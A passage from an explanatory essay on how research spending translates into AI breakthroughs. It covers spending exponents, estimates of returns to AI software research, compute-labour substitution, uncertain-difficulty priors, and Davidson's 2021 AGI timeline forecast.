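The dates also depend on spending plans and capability trends from 2025, so the rule linking the growth rates is now more useful than the dates.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) looks at a cut in one laboratory's research rather than a slowdown in its total compute. The laboratory divides its compute between research on more capable AI, safety research and customers. Gan asks whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research, which depends on how much delay a research cut would cause.

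In Gan's main scenario, the laboratory's compute doubles every six months and half of it goes to capability research. AI systems advance from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts in 18 months. The pace of research is proportional to the square root of its compute (α = 0.5). For a given amount of compute, the pace also rises tenfold over the 18 months, because better AI systems do research faster.

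Halving the research share reduces the pace to 71% of its previous value at any given date and level of capability. If compute stayed constant, that would stretch the 18 months to 25.5, a delay of 7.5 months. With compute doubling every six months, the laboratory finishes after 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months, because more compute is available for the later research. At that growth rate, halving the share puts research compute six months behind its old schedule, so the delay cannot exceed six months.

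Gan adds up research effort over time, and the laboratory reaches the endpoint when the total passes a fixed amount. The calculation for a random breakthrough with growing spending is almost the same, except that the amount is random.

The answer affects whether the compute for safety should come from capability research or from customers. In Gan's model, slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also delays the better services that finished systems would give customers. If capability research could release most of its compute to customers once it was finished, that delay would be a large loss, and taking compute from customers now would reduce the risk with a smaller one. Gan's 18-month period comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and several other inputs are assumptions, so the 4.1 months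 is an illustration, not a forecast.

Adding luck to the scenario would turn that single delay into a range. The total research needed could, for example, be exponentially distributed with Gan's fixed amount as its mean. Halving the research share would then cause a delay of about one month if the total were a tenth of the mean, and five months if it were 2.3 times the mean, a level it would exceed only one time in ten.

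## Why would extra money buy less than proportional speed, and how large is the exponent?

Suppose a funder pays for ten independent projects, each with a breakthrough rate of 1% a year, and needs only one of them to succeed. The chance that all ten fail for t years is e^(−0.01t) to the tenth power, or e^(−0.1t), so their combined rate is 10% a year. Twenty such projects would cost twice as much and have a combined rate of 20%, so α would be exactly 1.

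An exponent below 1 therefore needs an explanation. The rates add up this way only if the projects are independent, are equally promising, cost the same and can all run at once. In real research, each condition fails to some degree.

### What pulls the exponent below 1

Teams that don't know what the others are doing often try the same thing. Suppose a problem has 100 equally promising approaches, and each team picks one at random for the year. Fifty teams will try about 40 different approaches between them, 100 teams about 63, and 200 teams about 87. The first doubling raises the number of approaches tried by 60%, which corresponds to α = 0.68, and the second raises it by 37%, which corresponds to α = 0.45. Growth economists call this duplication "stepping on toes". A single laboratory can reduce it by coordinating its teams, but rival laboratories keep much of their work secret.

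In this example the exponent falls as the field gets more crowded. A constant α is an approximation that works over a limited range of budgets.

Funders also tend to pay for the most promising projects first. Suppose the project ranked k-th has a rate proportional to 1/√k, so the fourth-best has half the rate of the best. A funder who expands from the best 100 projects to the best 200 then raises the total rate by 44%, close to the 41% that α = 0.5 would give. If the rates fell faster, as 1/k, the total would grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of projects. Better judgement therefore lowers α. A funder who picked at random from the same list would have α = 1 until the list ran out, but would get a lower total rate on any budget too small to pay for every project.

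Researchers, like projects, vary in quality. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the standard growth model treats units of research as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If a laboratory has already hired the best people it can find, doubling its payroll will produce less than twice as much research.

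Higher spending can also raise the price of research inputs. If every laboratory doubled its budget at once and this pushed up the price of researchers and chips by 20%, the money would buy only 1.67 times as much research. α would then be 0.74, even if research itself had no diminishing returns. An economist who adjusts I for input prices would find α = 1 in this case, because the adjusted I would also rise only 1.67 times. A small laboratory that doubles its budget alone hardly affects prices, so its own exponent can be higher than the whole field's.

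Finally, some steps have to wait for others. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that a training run can take three months or more. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill argue that even infinitely many researchers of Radford's ability could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. Suppose that 2 years of a 10-year mean wait are fixed and the other 8 halve each time the budget doubles (α = 1). Three successive doublings then cut the mean wait to 6, 4 and 3 years. The first doubling is equivalent to α = 0.74 and the third to α = 0.42.

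A power law implausibly predicts that the rate of breakthroughs can rise without limit as spending rises. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current quality of AI software limits how much researchers can achieve at once. This avoids that prediction but makes the model harder to estimate.

Several small reductions in the exponent compound into a large one. If prices reduce it to 0.74 and duplication multiplies that by 0.68, the exponent is about 0.5. If the declining quality of projects then multiplies it by 0.7, it falls to about 0.35.

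### What could push it above 1

Fixed costs can produce increasing returns. Suppose a laboratory must spend $400 million a year on buildings, data and basic engineering before it can do any research, and that α = 1 for spending beyond this point. If its budget doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion, its research spending rises from $600 million to $1.6 billion and its breakthrough rate rises 2.7-fold, as it would with α = 1.4 and no fixed costs. The apparent α falls to 1.17 for the next doubling and 1.08 for the one after, so the increasing returns fade as the fixed cost becomes a smaller share of the budget.

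Some discoveries may also be possible only for a laboratory with a large budget. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives much larger gains when developers train with a lot of computing power than when they train with little. A laboratory that could afford only small experiments might test such an idea and drop it.

Larger teams can specialise, and researchers who share results quickly can build on each other's work within the same year. But larger teams also duplicate more work, and α exceeds 1 only if the benefits outweigh all the losses combined.

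### Returns within a year and ideas getting harder over time

Diminishing returns to spending within a year are easy to confuse with ideas getting harder to find, which means that next decade's problems need more research than this year's, however much the funder spends now. With Jones's separate exponents for the two, and A for the capability reached so far, the breakthrough rate is

h = c·I^α·A^(−β),

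where c is a constant. Research productivity, a, is therefore c·A^(−β), which falls as capability rises whenever β is above 0.

The table applies this to a laboratory with a rate of 10% a year on $1 billion, whose next breakthrough will double capability.

| α | β | Rate now on $2 billion | Rate on $1 billion after the breakthrough | Budget that restores a 10% rate after the breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
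| 0.5 | 0 | 14.1% | 10% | $1 billion |
| 0.5 | 1 | 14.1% | 5% | $4 billion |
| 1 | 0 | 20% | 10% | $1 billion |
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 5% | $2 billion |

Raising β from 0 to 1 doesn't change the value of extra money today, but it halves the rate after the breakthrough. Raising α from 0.5 to 1 makes extra money more useful today and doesn't change the later rate if the budget stays the same. The exponents interact only in the last column, because a laboratory with a low α has to spend much more to make up for harder problems.

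A funder needs only α and the current rate to estimate when the next breakthrough will come. Over a series of breakthroughs, β and the returns ratio, r = α/β, also matter. Permanently doubling research effort eventually raises capability to 2^r times the level it would otherwise have reached. The ratio also determines whether fully automated research would keep accelerating, so recent work on AI has focused more on r than on α.

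### Evidence from firms and from older technologies

Economists who model innovation by individual firms often set the exponent near 0.5. They usually support this with a regression of the logarithm of firms' patent counts on the logarithm of their research spending. The slope is the percentage rise in patents associated with a 1% rise in spending.

The firm-level slope of patents against research spending is weak evidence about AI breakthroughs. Most patents cover far smaller advances, and firms differ in how readily they apply for them. Research spending in any one year is a noisy measure of the work behind that year's patents, which biases the slope towards zero. The slope also doesn't capture what happens when every firm spends more. Firms would bid up salaries and duplicate more work, which lowers the exponent for the field, but they could also learn more from one another, which raises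 it.

Some models of AI progress assume the same value. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan sets the exponent on research compute at 0.5 and labels it an assumption in the list of inputs. In that model, half of what laboratories learn about safety also depends on the square root of the share of compute they give to safety research. A square root is convenient and plausible, but assuming it in several models doesn't add to the evidence for it.

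The best-known study of research productivity, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020), mainly concerns β. It compared the pace of progress with research effort in computer chips, agriculture, medicine and other fields. In most of them, the same rate of progress took more and more effort. To keep doubling chip density every two years, for instance, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

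The chip figures fit more than one exponent, so an economist has to assume a value for α to estimate how much harder the ideas became. If α = 1, an 18-fold increase in effort would have made progress 18 times as fast on an equally hard problem, so research productivity must have fallen 18-fold. If α = 0.5, the same increase would have made progress only 4.2 times as fast, so productivity must have fallen 4.2-fold.

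### Estimates of the ratio for AI software

For AI, researchers usually measure progress in software by the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. If the requirement falls to a third in a year, software efficiency has tripled. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how to get the returns ratio from two growth rates. If software efficiency, A, grows at a steady rate g_A while research input grows at g_R, the extra research must exactly offset the increasing difficulty. That means α·g_R = β·g_A, and so

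r = α/β = g_A/g_R.

They take both software efficiency and research input to have tripled every year, which gives a ratio of 1.

Ho and Whitfill estimated the ratio in two ways. They first looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. For each field, they combined the number of published papers, as a measure of research input, with earlier estimates of how fast software had improved. Their central estimates were above 1 in all three fields.

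Ho and Whitfill's second method uses OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They guess that two-thirds of research money goes to compute, which makes the combined input grow about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, so the ratio of software growth to input growth is about 0.96.

Tadepalli looks mainly at the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance, because needing less compute per model lets a laboratory run more automated researchers. He divides the growth of this compute efficiency by the growth of laboratory staff and gets 1.07. He also collects other estimates. Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied computer chess. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) based its estimate on computer vision, and Forethought's *Will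 AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compared several kinds of software.

| Source | Field or data | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | none given |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Leading AI laboratories | 1 | none given |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
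| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | above 1 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | Several kinds of software | none given | 1–4 |

The central estimates cluster around 1 or a little above it, and all but one of the ranges include 1. The estimates are not fully independent. Davidson and Houlden say that their paper and Forethought's both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates, and Tadepalli takes part of his staff growth figure from Ho and Whitfill. The chess estimate has the lowest central value in the table. It also has the best data on results, because chess program ratings give a whole history of improvement and not just an average trend.

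Both growth rates behind these ratios are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly software progress that range from 1.5-fold for small models, through 2.5-fold for large ones, to tenfold for all kinds of software improvement combined. If research input triples every year, these estimates give ratios of 0.37, 0.83 and 2.1.

Research input is also hard to measure. Total spending overstates its growth when salaries rise and understates it when chips get cheaper, and Cunningham and colleagues know of no ready-made price index for AI research. Ho and Whitfill use spending to measure the growth of OpenAI's compute. If the price of compute had fallen by 30% a year, for example, OpenAI's research input would have grown faster than they calculate, and the ratio would be 0.79 instead of 0.96.

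AI systems that write code make research input even harder to count. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Even a small share of the budget, growing that fast, adds noticeably to the growth of research input. This would lower the ratio if software progress had not sped up.

Leaving out research done elsewhere can bias the ratio in the other direction. Language models use residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision, and companies build on academic research. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has grown more slowly than research at the companies. If so, counting both would lower the measured growth of research input and raise the ratio.

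### Why the same data fit many exponents

A ratio of 1 could mean that α and β are both 0.5, both 1 or both 1.4. If research input and software efficiency have each tripled every year, all three pairs fit the record perfectly. Their predictions differ only when research input departs from its trend.

Suppose research effort suddenly doubles and then stays at twice what it would otherwise have been. In all three cases, software eventually becomes twice as efficient as it would have been. The table shows how quickly this happens.

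| α and β | Immediate rise in the speed of progress | Time until software is 41% ahead of its old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 13 months |
| 1 | 100% | 6 months |
| 1.4 | 164% | 4 months |

A 41% lead is half of the final gain in proportional terms, since 1.41 × 1.41 ≈ 2. A researcher would need a sudden change in research effort, and frequent measurements of software quality around it, to tell the three cases apart. Ho and Whitfill had only a single average rate of progress for each field. Spending, staff, compute and capability have also grown together fairly smoothly, so it is hard to separate the immediate effect of research from the slow effect of problems getting harder.

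Tadepalli's model has a version of the same problem, because its level of technology has no natural unit. Relabelling that level changes β without changing anything observable, so he estimates ratios and does not report separate exponents.

Experiments could avoid this problem. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. They propose this to learn whether labour and compute can substitute for each other, but the answer about doubling both would also give α directly. If managers expected 50% more progress from doubling both, α would be about 0.58. This figure would apply to one team or laboratory, and would leave out higher prices and duplicated work across the field.

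### Where 1.40 and 1.01 come from

Recent papers on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own development, quote separate values of 1.40 for α and 1.01 for β. Li and colleagues use both numbers in their random model, "for illustration only", and credit them to Chan and colleagues. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. All three papers therefore rest on one set of estimates, for which Ho and Whitfill measured research by counting published papers.

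In a footnote, Ho and Whitfill call earlier estimates unrealistic because the exponent on research input was above 1, and explain that the data are too limited to estimate the individual exponents well. They hope the ratio is more reliable. Their calculation was Bayesian, so it started from a broad range of possible values and narrowed it using data. If the data mainly determine the ratio, the central values for the individual exponents depend heavily on the starting range. The figure of 1.40 may therefore reflect the choice of that range as much as the data.

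If α were 1.4, doubling the budget of the laboratory with a 10-year mean wait would cut that wait to 3.8 years and reduce the expected total cost of a breakthrough from $10 billion to $7.6 billion. Merging two equal laboratories would raise their combined breakthrough rate by 32% with no extra spending. Returns like these may occur over some range of budgets, as in the example with fixed costs, but they are hard to believe for a whole field in which many teams already compete for the same researchers and ideas. Gan and Tadepalli both restrict the exponent to 1 or less.

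Rising compute could have produced the high value. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers and compute grew together, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger computers. Suppose the number of papers grew by 20% a year while total research input, including compute, grew by 50%. Someone who counted only papers would then estimate α at 1.40 when its true value was 0.63. The same mistake would inflate the returns ratio by a factor of 2.2. Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of authors who published in a field, and Ho and Whitfill describe it as the number of papers, but either count has this problem.

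Most estimates could also be biased downwards because they leave out better tools for using a model and any training after the main stage. Chan and colleagues add that the equation comes from economies that grow by a few per cent a year, so nobody has checked it at the speeds an intelligence explosion would involve.

A lower α leaves the ratio α/β unchanged if β is proportionally lower too. α = 1.40 with β = 1.01 gives a ratio of 1.39, and so does α = 0.5 with β = 0.36. Evidence for a ratio above 1 is therefore compatible with α = 0.5, at which doubling this year's budget would raise the breakthrough rate by only 41%.

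### Can researchers and computers replace each other?

So far α has described the effect of a larger budget that buys more of everything. In practice a laboratory may be able to hire quickly but have to wait a year for chips, or the reverse. The gain from increasing only one input depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which laboratories would change their ratio of compute to labour if the relative price of the two changed by 1%. At σ = 0, they need the two in fixed proportions. Below 1, a shortage of either input eventually limits progress, however much they have of the other. Above 1, enough of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other.

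The table shows how research input grows when a laboratory that initially spends equal amounts on researchers and compute adds only researchers. Each value is a multiple of the original input, before any diminishing returns from α.

| σ | Twice the researchers | Ten times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.61 | 1.36 | 2.1 | 3 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 32 |
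| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | no limit |

The elasticity almost entirely determines the effect of an enormous increase in researchers, but it makes little difference to the effect of a doubling unless it is close to zero. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61 as his main value and allows anything from 0 to 0.83. Over that range, the maximum gain from unlimited researchers varies from none to 32-fold. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a similar figure, about 30, for an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers at the upper value of σ. This uncertainty is therefore a bigger problem for forecasts about millions of AI researchers than for a funder deciding whether to double a budget.

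Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour directly. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and examined how spending on the two inputs changed with their relative prices. If laboratories spend a larger share of their budget on compute when it gets cheaper relative to staff, the two inputs are substitutes.

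Whether researchers can substitute for compute depends on how large experiments have to be. If laboratories can learn from experiments of any size, as one version of the model assumes, compute and researchers come out as substitutes. In the other version, useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, and the two come out as very strong complements, so extra researchers achieve little without extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Small experiments can miss what works at full scale, though developers already predict some results for large models from much smaller ones.

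Ho and Whitfill also consider the middle case, σ = 1, where a shortage of either input doesn't completely block progress. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending, the exponent on researchers alone is a third of α. A laboratory with α = 0.9 for its whole budget would then have an exponent of 0.3 for hiring alone, and doubling its staff without buying more compute would raise the breakthrough rate by 23%. The same correction divides all of their returns ratios by three, which puts them below 1.

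### The range that the evidence allows

Nobody has measured α for AI breakthroughs. The growth data constrain only the ratio of α to β, so even an α of 0.1 would fit them if β were equally small. Laboratories' spending is evidence against a value that low, because a fivefold rise in research spending would then raise the breakthrough rate by only 17%. This evidence is weak, since companies also spend to keep up with rivals and may misjudge how much progress the money buys.

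An exponent from 0.3 to 1 is reasonable for a budget that buys more of every input and has about a year to take effect. The exponent is 1 if projects are independent and equally good and prices stay constant. It falls to 0.3 if duplication, weaker projects and higher prices each moderately reduce the gain. A convenient middle value is 0.5, which has some indirect support from studies of firms. Doubling the budget raises the breakthrough rate by 23% with an exponent of 0.3 and by 100% with an exponent of 1.

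The exponent can fall outside the range in some situations. It could be well below 0.3 when only one input can grow, or when the money has only a few months to take effect. It could be above 1 for a laboratory still too small to cover its fixed costs or run useful experiments.

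## What if nobody knows how hard the breakthrough is?

So far we have assumed that the laboratory knows its breakthrough rate and is uncertain only about when the breakthrough will come. In practice nobody would know whether the rate was 10% a year or 0.1%, because research productivity, a, depends on how hard an unsolved problem is. When a is unknown, the wait is no longer memoryless, even if every assumption about the research stays the same.

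Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion a year, and its annual breakthrough rate at that spending is either 20% (an easy problem) or 2% (a hard one). If it thinks both equally likely, its expected rate is 11%. An easy problem has a 37% chance of remaining unsolved after five years and a hard one has a 90% chance, so five years of failure reduce the probability that the problem is easy from 50% to 29%, and the expected rate falls to 7.2%. After 20 years of failure, the probability of an easy problem is 3% and the expected rate is 2.5%, although the true rate has not changed.

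### How much each failure counts

A year of failure on a large budget is stronger evidence than a year on a small one. The natural measure of past work is effective effort,

E = ∫ I(s)^α ds,

which is the sum of I^α over time. (It has nothing to do with the E in E[T].) The cumulative hazard is then a·E, and the chance of no breakthrough is e^(−aE). If we measure I in multiples of today's budget, a is the breakthrough rate at today's budget and E counts years of work at today's budget. At α = 0.5, a past year on four times the money counts as two years, and a past year on a quarter of the money counts as six months.

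To forecast, the laboratory also needs a prior, a probability distribution that describes its beliefs about a before any research has failed. A convenient choice is the gamma distribution, in which the probability of each value of a is proportional to

a^(k−1)·e^(−θa).

The mean of this prior is k/θ. The standard deviation is the mean divided by √k, so a small k, called the shape, means the forecaster is very unsure of the rate. Roughly, a forecaster with this prior knows as much as someone who has seen k breakthroughs in θ years of work on similar problems. With k = 1 and θ = 10, the expected rate is 10% a year, but there is about a 10% chance that the true rate is below 1% and about a 10% chance that it is above 23%.

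The gamma is convenient because failure leaves its form unchanged. To update on effort E without success, multiply the prior by e^(−aE), the chance of that failure for each value of a. The result is proportional to a^(k−1)·e^(−(θ+E)a), which is another gamma with θ + E in place of θ. The expected rate therefore falls from k/θ to k/(θ+E). The area under the curve a^(k−1)·e^(−θa) is proportional to 1/θ^k, so the overall chance of failure, averaged over all values of a, is the ratio of the new area to the old:

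P(no breakthrough after effort E) = (θ/(θ+E))^k.

This is a form of the Pareto distribution, which economists use to describe the incomes of the very rich. Its tail shrinks as a power of E, much more slowly than the exponential's.

| Chance of a breakthrough within | Rate known to be 10% | Unknown rate (k = 1, θ = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 5 years | 39% | 33% |
| 10 years | 63% | 50% |
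| 50 years | 99.3% | 83% |
| 100 years | 99.995% | 91% |

Not knowing the breakthrough rate hardly changes the forecast for the first year or two. But while someone who knows the rate can be almost certain that the breakthrough will happen within a century, someone who doesn't should allow a 9% chance that it won't.

### An infinite mean and a finite median

With a constant budget, the median wait is θ·(2^(1/k) − 1), which is 10 years in this example. The mean wait is θ/(k−1) if k is above 1 and infinite otherwise.

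The mean wait is infinite because there is a small probability that the problem is very hard. With k = 1, there is about a 1% chance that the rate is below 0.1% a year, a 0.1% chance that it is below 0.01%, and so on. Each step is ten times less likely but makes the wait ten times longer, so each adds about the same amount to the mean, and the steps never end. A forecaster with beliefs like these can't sensibly quote an expected date or an expected number of years saved by extra spending, but can still quote medians and probabilities.

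The main result for a one-off rise in spending also holds. Multiplying the budget by m still shrinks every percentile of the wait to m^(−α) times its former length, whatever the values of k and θ. In this example, doubling the budget at α = 0.5 cuts the median wait from 10 years to 7.1, although the mean is infinite with either budget.

The mean wait becomes finite again if spending grows, because the effort devoted to even a very hard problem then grows exponentially. If the laboratory's budget doubles every year, its mean wait falls from infinity to 5 years.

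### Why decades of failure may say little

If spending has grown at the rate g for a long time, adding up all the past effort gives

E = 1/(αg)

years at today's budget. With spending that doubles every year and α = 0.5, that is 2.9 years, however long ago the research began. Researchers have worked on AI for about 70 years, usually counted from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. The table gives the value of such a history at three growth rates.

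| Growth in spending over 70 years | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 48 years | 38 years | 24 years |
| 20% a year | 18 years | 11 years | 5.5 years |
| Doubling every year | 4.8 years | 2.9 years | 1.4 years |

A low α makes old failures count for more because it implies that the small budgets of the past bought more research per dollar. AI spending has not doubled every year since 1956, so the last row describes a young line of research better than the whole field.

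In the example with k = 1 and θ = 10, past research equivalent to 2.9 years at today's budget lowers the expected rate only from 10% to 7.8%. Seventy years at today's budget would have lowered it to 1.25%. But if the budget keeps doubling, the next two years will contain as much effective effort as all the years before them, so a breakthrough that hasn't arrived by then should look noticeably harder than it does now.

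A full forecast for this laboratory starts from the prior updated on its past, which gives k = 1 and θ = 12.9. The table shows the effect of doubling the laboratory's budget today.

| Spending from today | Median wait | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at $1 billion | 12.9 years | 28% | 44% |
| Constant at $2 billion | 9.1 years | 35% | 52% |
| Doubling yearly from $1 billion | 4.9 years | 51% | 87% |
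| Doubling yearly from $2 billion | 4.1 years | 60% | 91% |

The doubling saves almost four years on a constant budget and a little over nine months on a growing one. These figures hold only if the breakthrough is possible. A laboratory that initially saw a 10% chance that it was impossible should now raise that to 12.5% and reduce every percentage in the table by an eighth.

If the budget doubles every year, the expected rate starts at 7.8% a year and levels off at k·α·g, about 35%, whereas it would keep rising if a were known. It levels off because each year's failure eventually lowers the estimate of a enough to cancel the effect of the larger budget. The limit doesn't depend on θ, so forecasters who started with very different views of the difficulty would come to agree on the yearly chance if they agreed on k and the failures went on long enough.

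### Ignorance without a scale

The prior above still needs a θ, which sets roughly how hard the problem is. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, tried to do without one. They wanted to predict when researchers would be able to see clearly how much work is left, rather than when AGI itself would arrive. *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives their metaphor for that point, an aircraft starting to taxi to the runway.

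They proposed a Pareto distribution for this "time to taxi" and gave three reasons. The first comes from dimensional analysis. If we know nothing about how long something takes, no length of time should be special, and power laws are the distributions that keep the same form whether time is measured in days or decades. The second links the Pareto to stable distributions, a family that arises when many random quantities add up. The third is the derivation above, which treats the wait as exponential with an unknown rate.

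Letting θ go to zero in that derivation gives the scale-free version. After past effort E₀, the probability that the problem is still unsolved after further effort E is (E₀/(E₀+E))^k, and with k = 1 the median further effort equals the effort so far. On a constant budget, a problem that has gone unsolved for 30 years has an even chance of staying unsolved for 30 more. If spending doubles every year and α = 0.5, the median wait is about two years, whether the work began five years ago or fifty. Getting such a strong forecast from almost no information is a good reason to distrust a prior that assumes nothing about the difficulty.

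Fallenstein and Mennen concluded that a Pareto distribution gives more reason to favour strategies that produce results soon than a less skewed distribution with the same median. With k = 1 and a median of 10 years, the Pareto gives a 9% chance that the event happens within a year, compared with 0.1% for a normal distribution with the same median and a standard deviation of three years.

### Logarithmic returns

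In a series of essays on how to prioritize research problems, Owen Cotton-Barratt uses a model without luck. He assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty D and stays wholly unsolved until researchers have spent D in total. His examples include fusion power, the Goldbach conjecture, and machine superintelligence.

For a forecaster, this is nearly equivalent to a random wait. In the random model, the effort needed is the random target for the cumulative hazard, divided by a. A forecaster who knows neither the target nor a has a single distribution for the effort needed, and can't tell how much of its spread comes from chance and how much from ignorance.

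Cotton-Barratt is interested in problems whose difficulty we don't know even to the nearest power of ten. As a rough test, no tenfold range of D should hold more than 30% of the probability. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, such beliefs form a wide, smooth hump, which he approximates with a flat box running from x, the least the solution could plausibly cost, to y, the most. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is then

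ln(z/x)/ln(y/x).

Each doubling of total spending adds the same amount to the chance of success. If z has already been spent without success, the next dollar has a 1/(z·ln(y/z)) chance of solving the problem. Under a scale-free Pareto, that chance is k/z, so in both cases the value of a dollar falls roughly in inverse proportion to what others have already spent.

To compare this with a power law, suppose a laboratory has spent $10 billion without success and believes that the full cost could be anywhere from $10 billion to $10 trillion, with equal probability for each doubling. If it spends $1 billion a year for ten more years, its chance of success is 10%. The other rows show random-breakthrough models with a known rate, set to give the same 10%.

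| Chance of success within 10 years | $1 billion a year | $10 billion a year | $100 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic returns | 10% | 35% | 67% |
| Power law, α = 0.3 | 10% | 19% | 34% |
| Power law, α = 0.5 | 10% | 28% | 65% |
| Power law, α = 1 | 10% | 65% | almost 100% |

The logarithmic row is close to α = 0.5 here, but it would not be over a different period. Raising the annual budget from $1 billion to $10 billion multiplies the chance of a breakthrough by 7.3 over one year, 3.5 over ten years and 1.9 over a century. In the logarithmic model, the chance depends on how large the new spending is relative to everything already spent, and even $10 billion only doubles the total in a single year.

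The diminishing returns in the logarithmic row also have a different cause. A model with α below 1 penalises faster spending, but Cotton-Barratt's model does not, because D is the same at any speed. Returns in his model diminish because spending without success is evidence that the problem is harder than it might have been. Both effects can hold at once, and effective effort then replaces dollars in the logarithm.

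Cotton-Barratt admits the box is crude, though in the central range of his example it is rarely wrong by much more than a factor of two. It fails when we know more about the difficulty. If part of the work is long but predictable, the total can't be less than that part. If a slow but certain method exists, probability concentrates at the cost of that method. And we can often see that the next $100 won't solve a problem.

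In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt points out that a bad guess about the difficulty matters little. He uses the example of nuclear fusion, assuming research spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1 trillion a year, and an even chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its current level. Each extra dollar then yields about $22 of benefit. If the even chance required 10,000 times as much spending, the benefit would fall only by half, to $11, because it depends on the logarithm of the multiple. A problem that might be impossible, or that nobody could solve soon at any price, needs a separate discount.

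Cotton-Barratt also argues that in a field with many problems, actual returns should be logarithmic, not just expected returns. If difficulties are spread evenly over several powers of ten and harder problems are no more valuable than easy ones, each doubling of total spending should produce about the same benefit. He checked whether this depends on how researchers choose problems. In one example, they work in parallel on 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. With logarithmic returns, an extra unit of resources would be one-fifth as valuable after 1,000 units of spending as after 200, and the model gave about one-quarter. The argument fails if some discoveries are worth far more than others, so someone waiting for a single large breakthrough in AI can rely only on the forecast for one problem.

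### Davidson's forecast of 2021

The most detailed attempt to apply this reasoning to AI is Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy and published in March 2021. Davidson asked what someone should believe about when AGI would arrive if they had been isolated since 1956 and knew only how much work had gone into AI each year and that nobody had yet built AGI. His definition of AGI also required the system to cost no more than a human doing the same task.

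He started with Laplace's rule of succession, treating each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success, and every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the outset. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years, so the rule gave a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

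Davidson rejected this figure because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. The ten-year chance also depends on the length of a trial. It is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter account by Davidson, compares using the rule to seeing a month-old building and guessing that it will stand for only another month. That guess ignores what we know about how long buildings last, just as the rule ignores what we know about how long ambitious research takes.

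He therefore replaced Laplace's starting chance of one half with a much lower "first-trial probability", 1/N. After n failures, the chance on the next trial becomes

1/(N + n/v),

where v is a number of "virtual successes" that measures confidence in the starting value. This is the expected rate from the gamma prior, k/(θ+E), with v as k and N as θ/k. Davidson chose v by asking which updates looked sensible. If the chance starts at 1 in 100, then 50 failures reduce it to 1 in 600 at v = 0.1, which he thought far too large a change, and to 1 in 105 at v = 10, which he thought too small. At v = 1 it becomes 1 in 150. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1, and for those values the expected number of trials is infinite.

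The first-trial probability matters much more, and he had no direct evidence for it. He used four reference classes, groups of past cases that AGI might resemble:

- **Ambitious goals of serious scientific fields.** He listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and thought AGI deserved at least a 5% chance in its first 50 years. That implies a yearly chance of at least 1 in 1,000. He gave this class the most weight, while noting that a list of successes is a biased sample.
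- **Technologies that transformed work and society.** He counted two, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and assumed that such changes are likelier in years of faster technological progress. On that basis he favoured a ceiling of about 1 in 100.
- **Other technologies that scientists are now pursuing.** If each had a high yearly chance, the world should expect more revolutions than it gets. This also suggested a ceiling near 1 in 100, but he gave it little weight.
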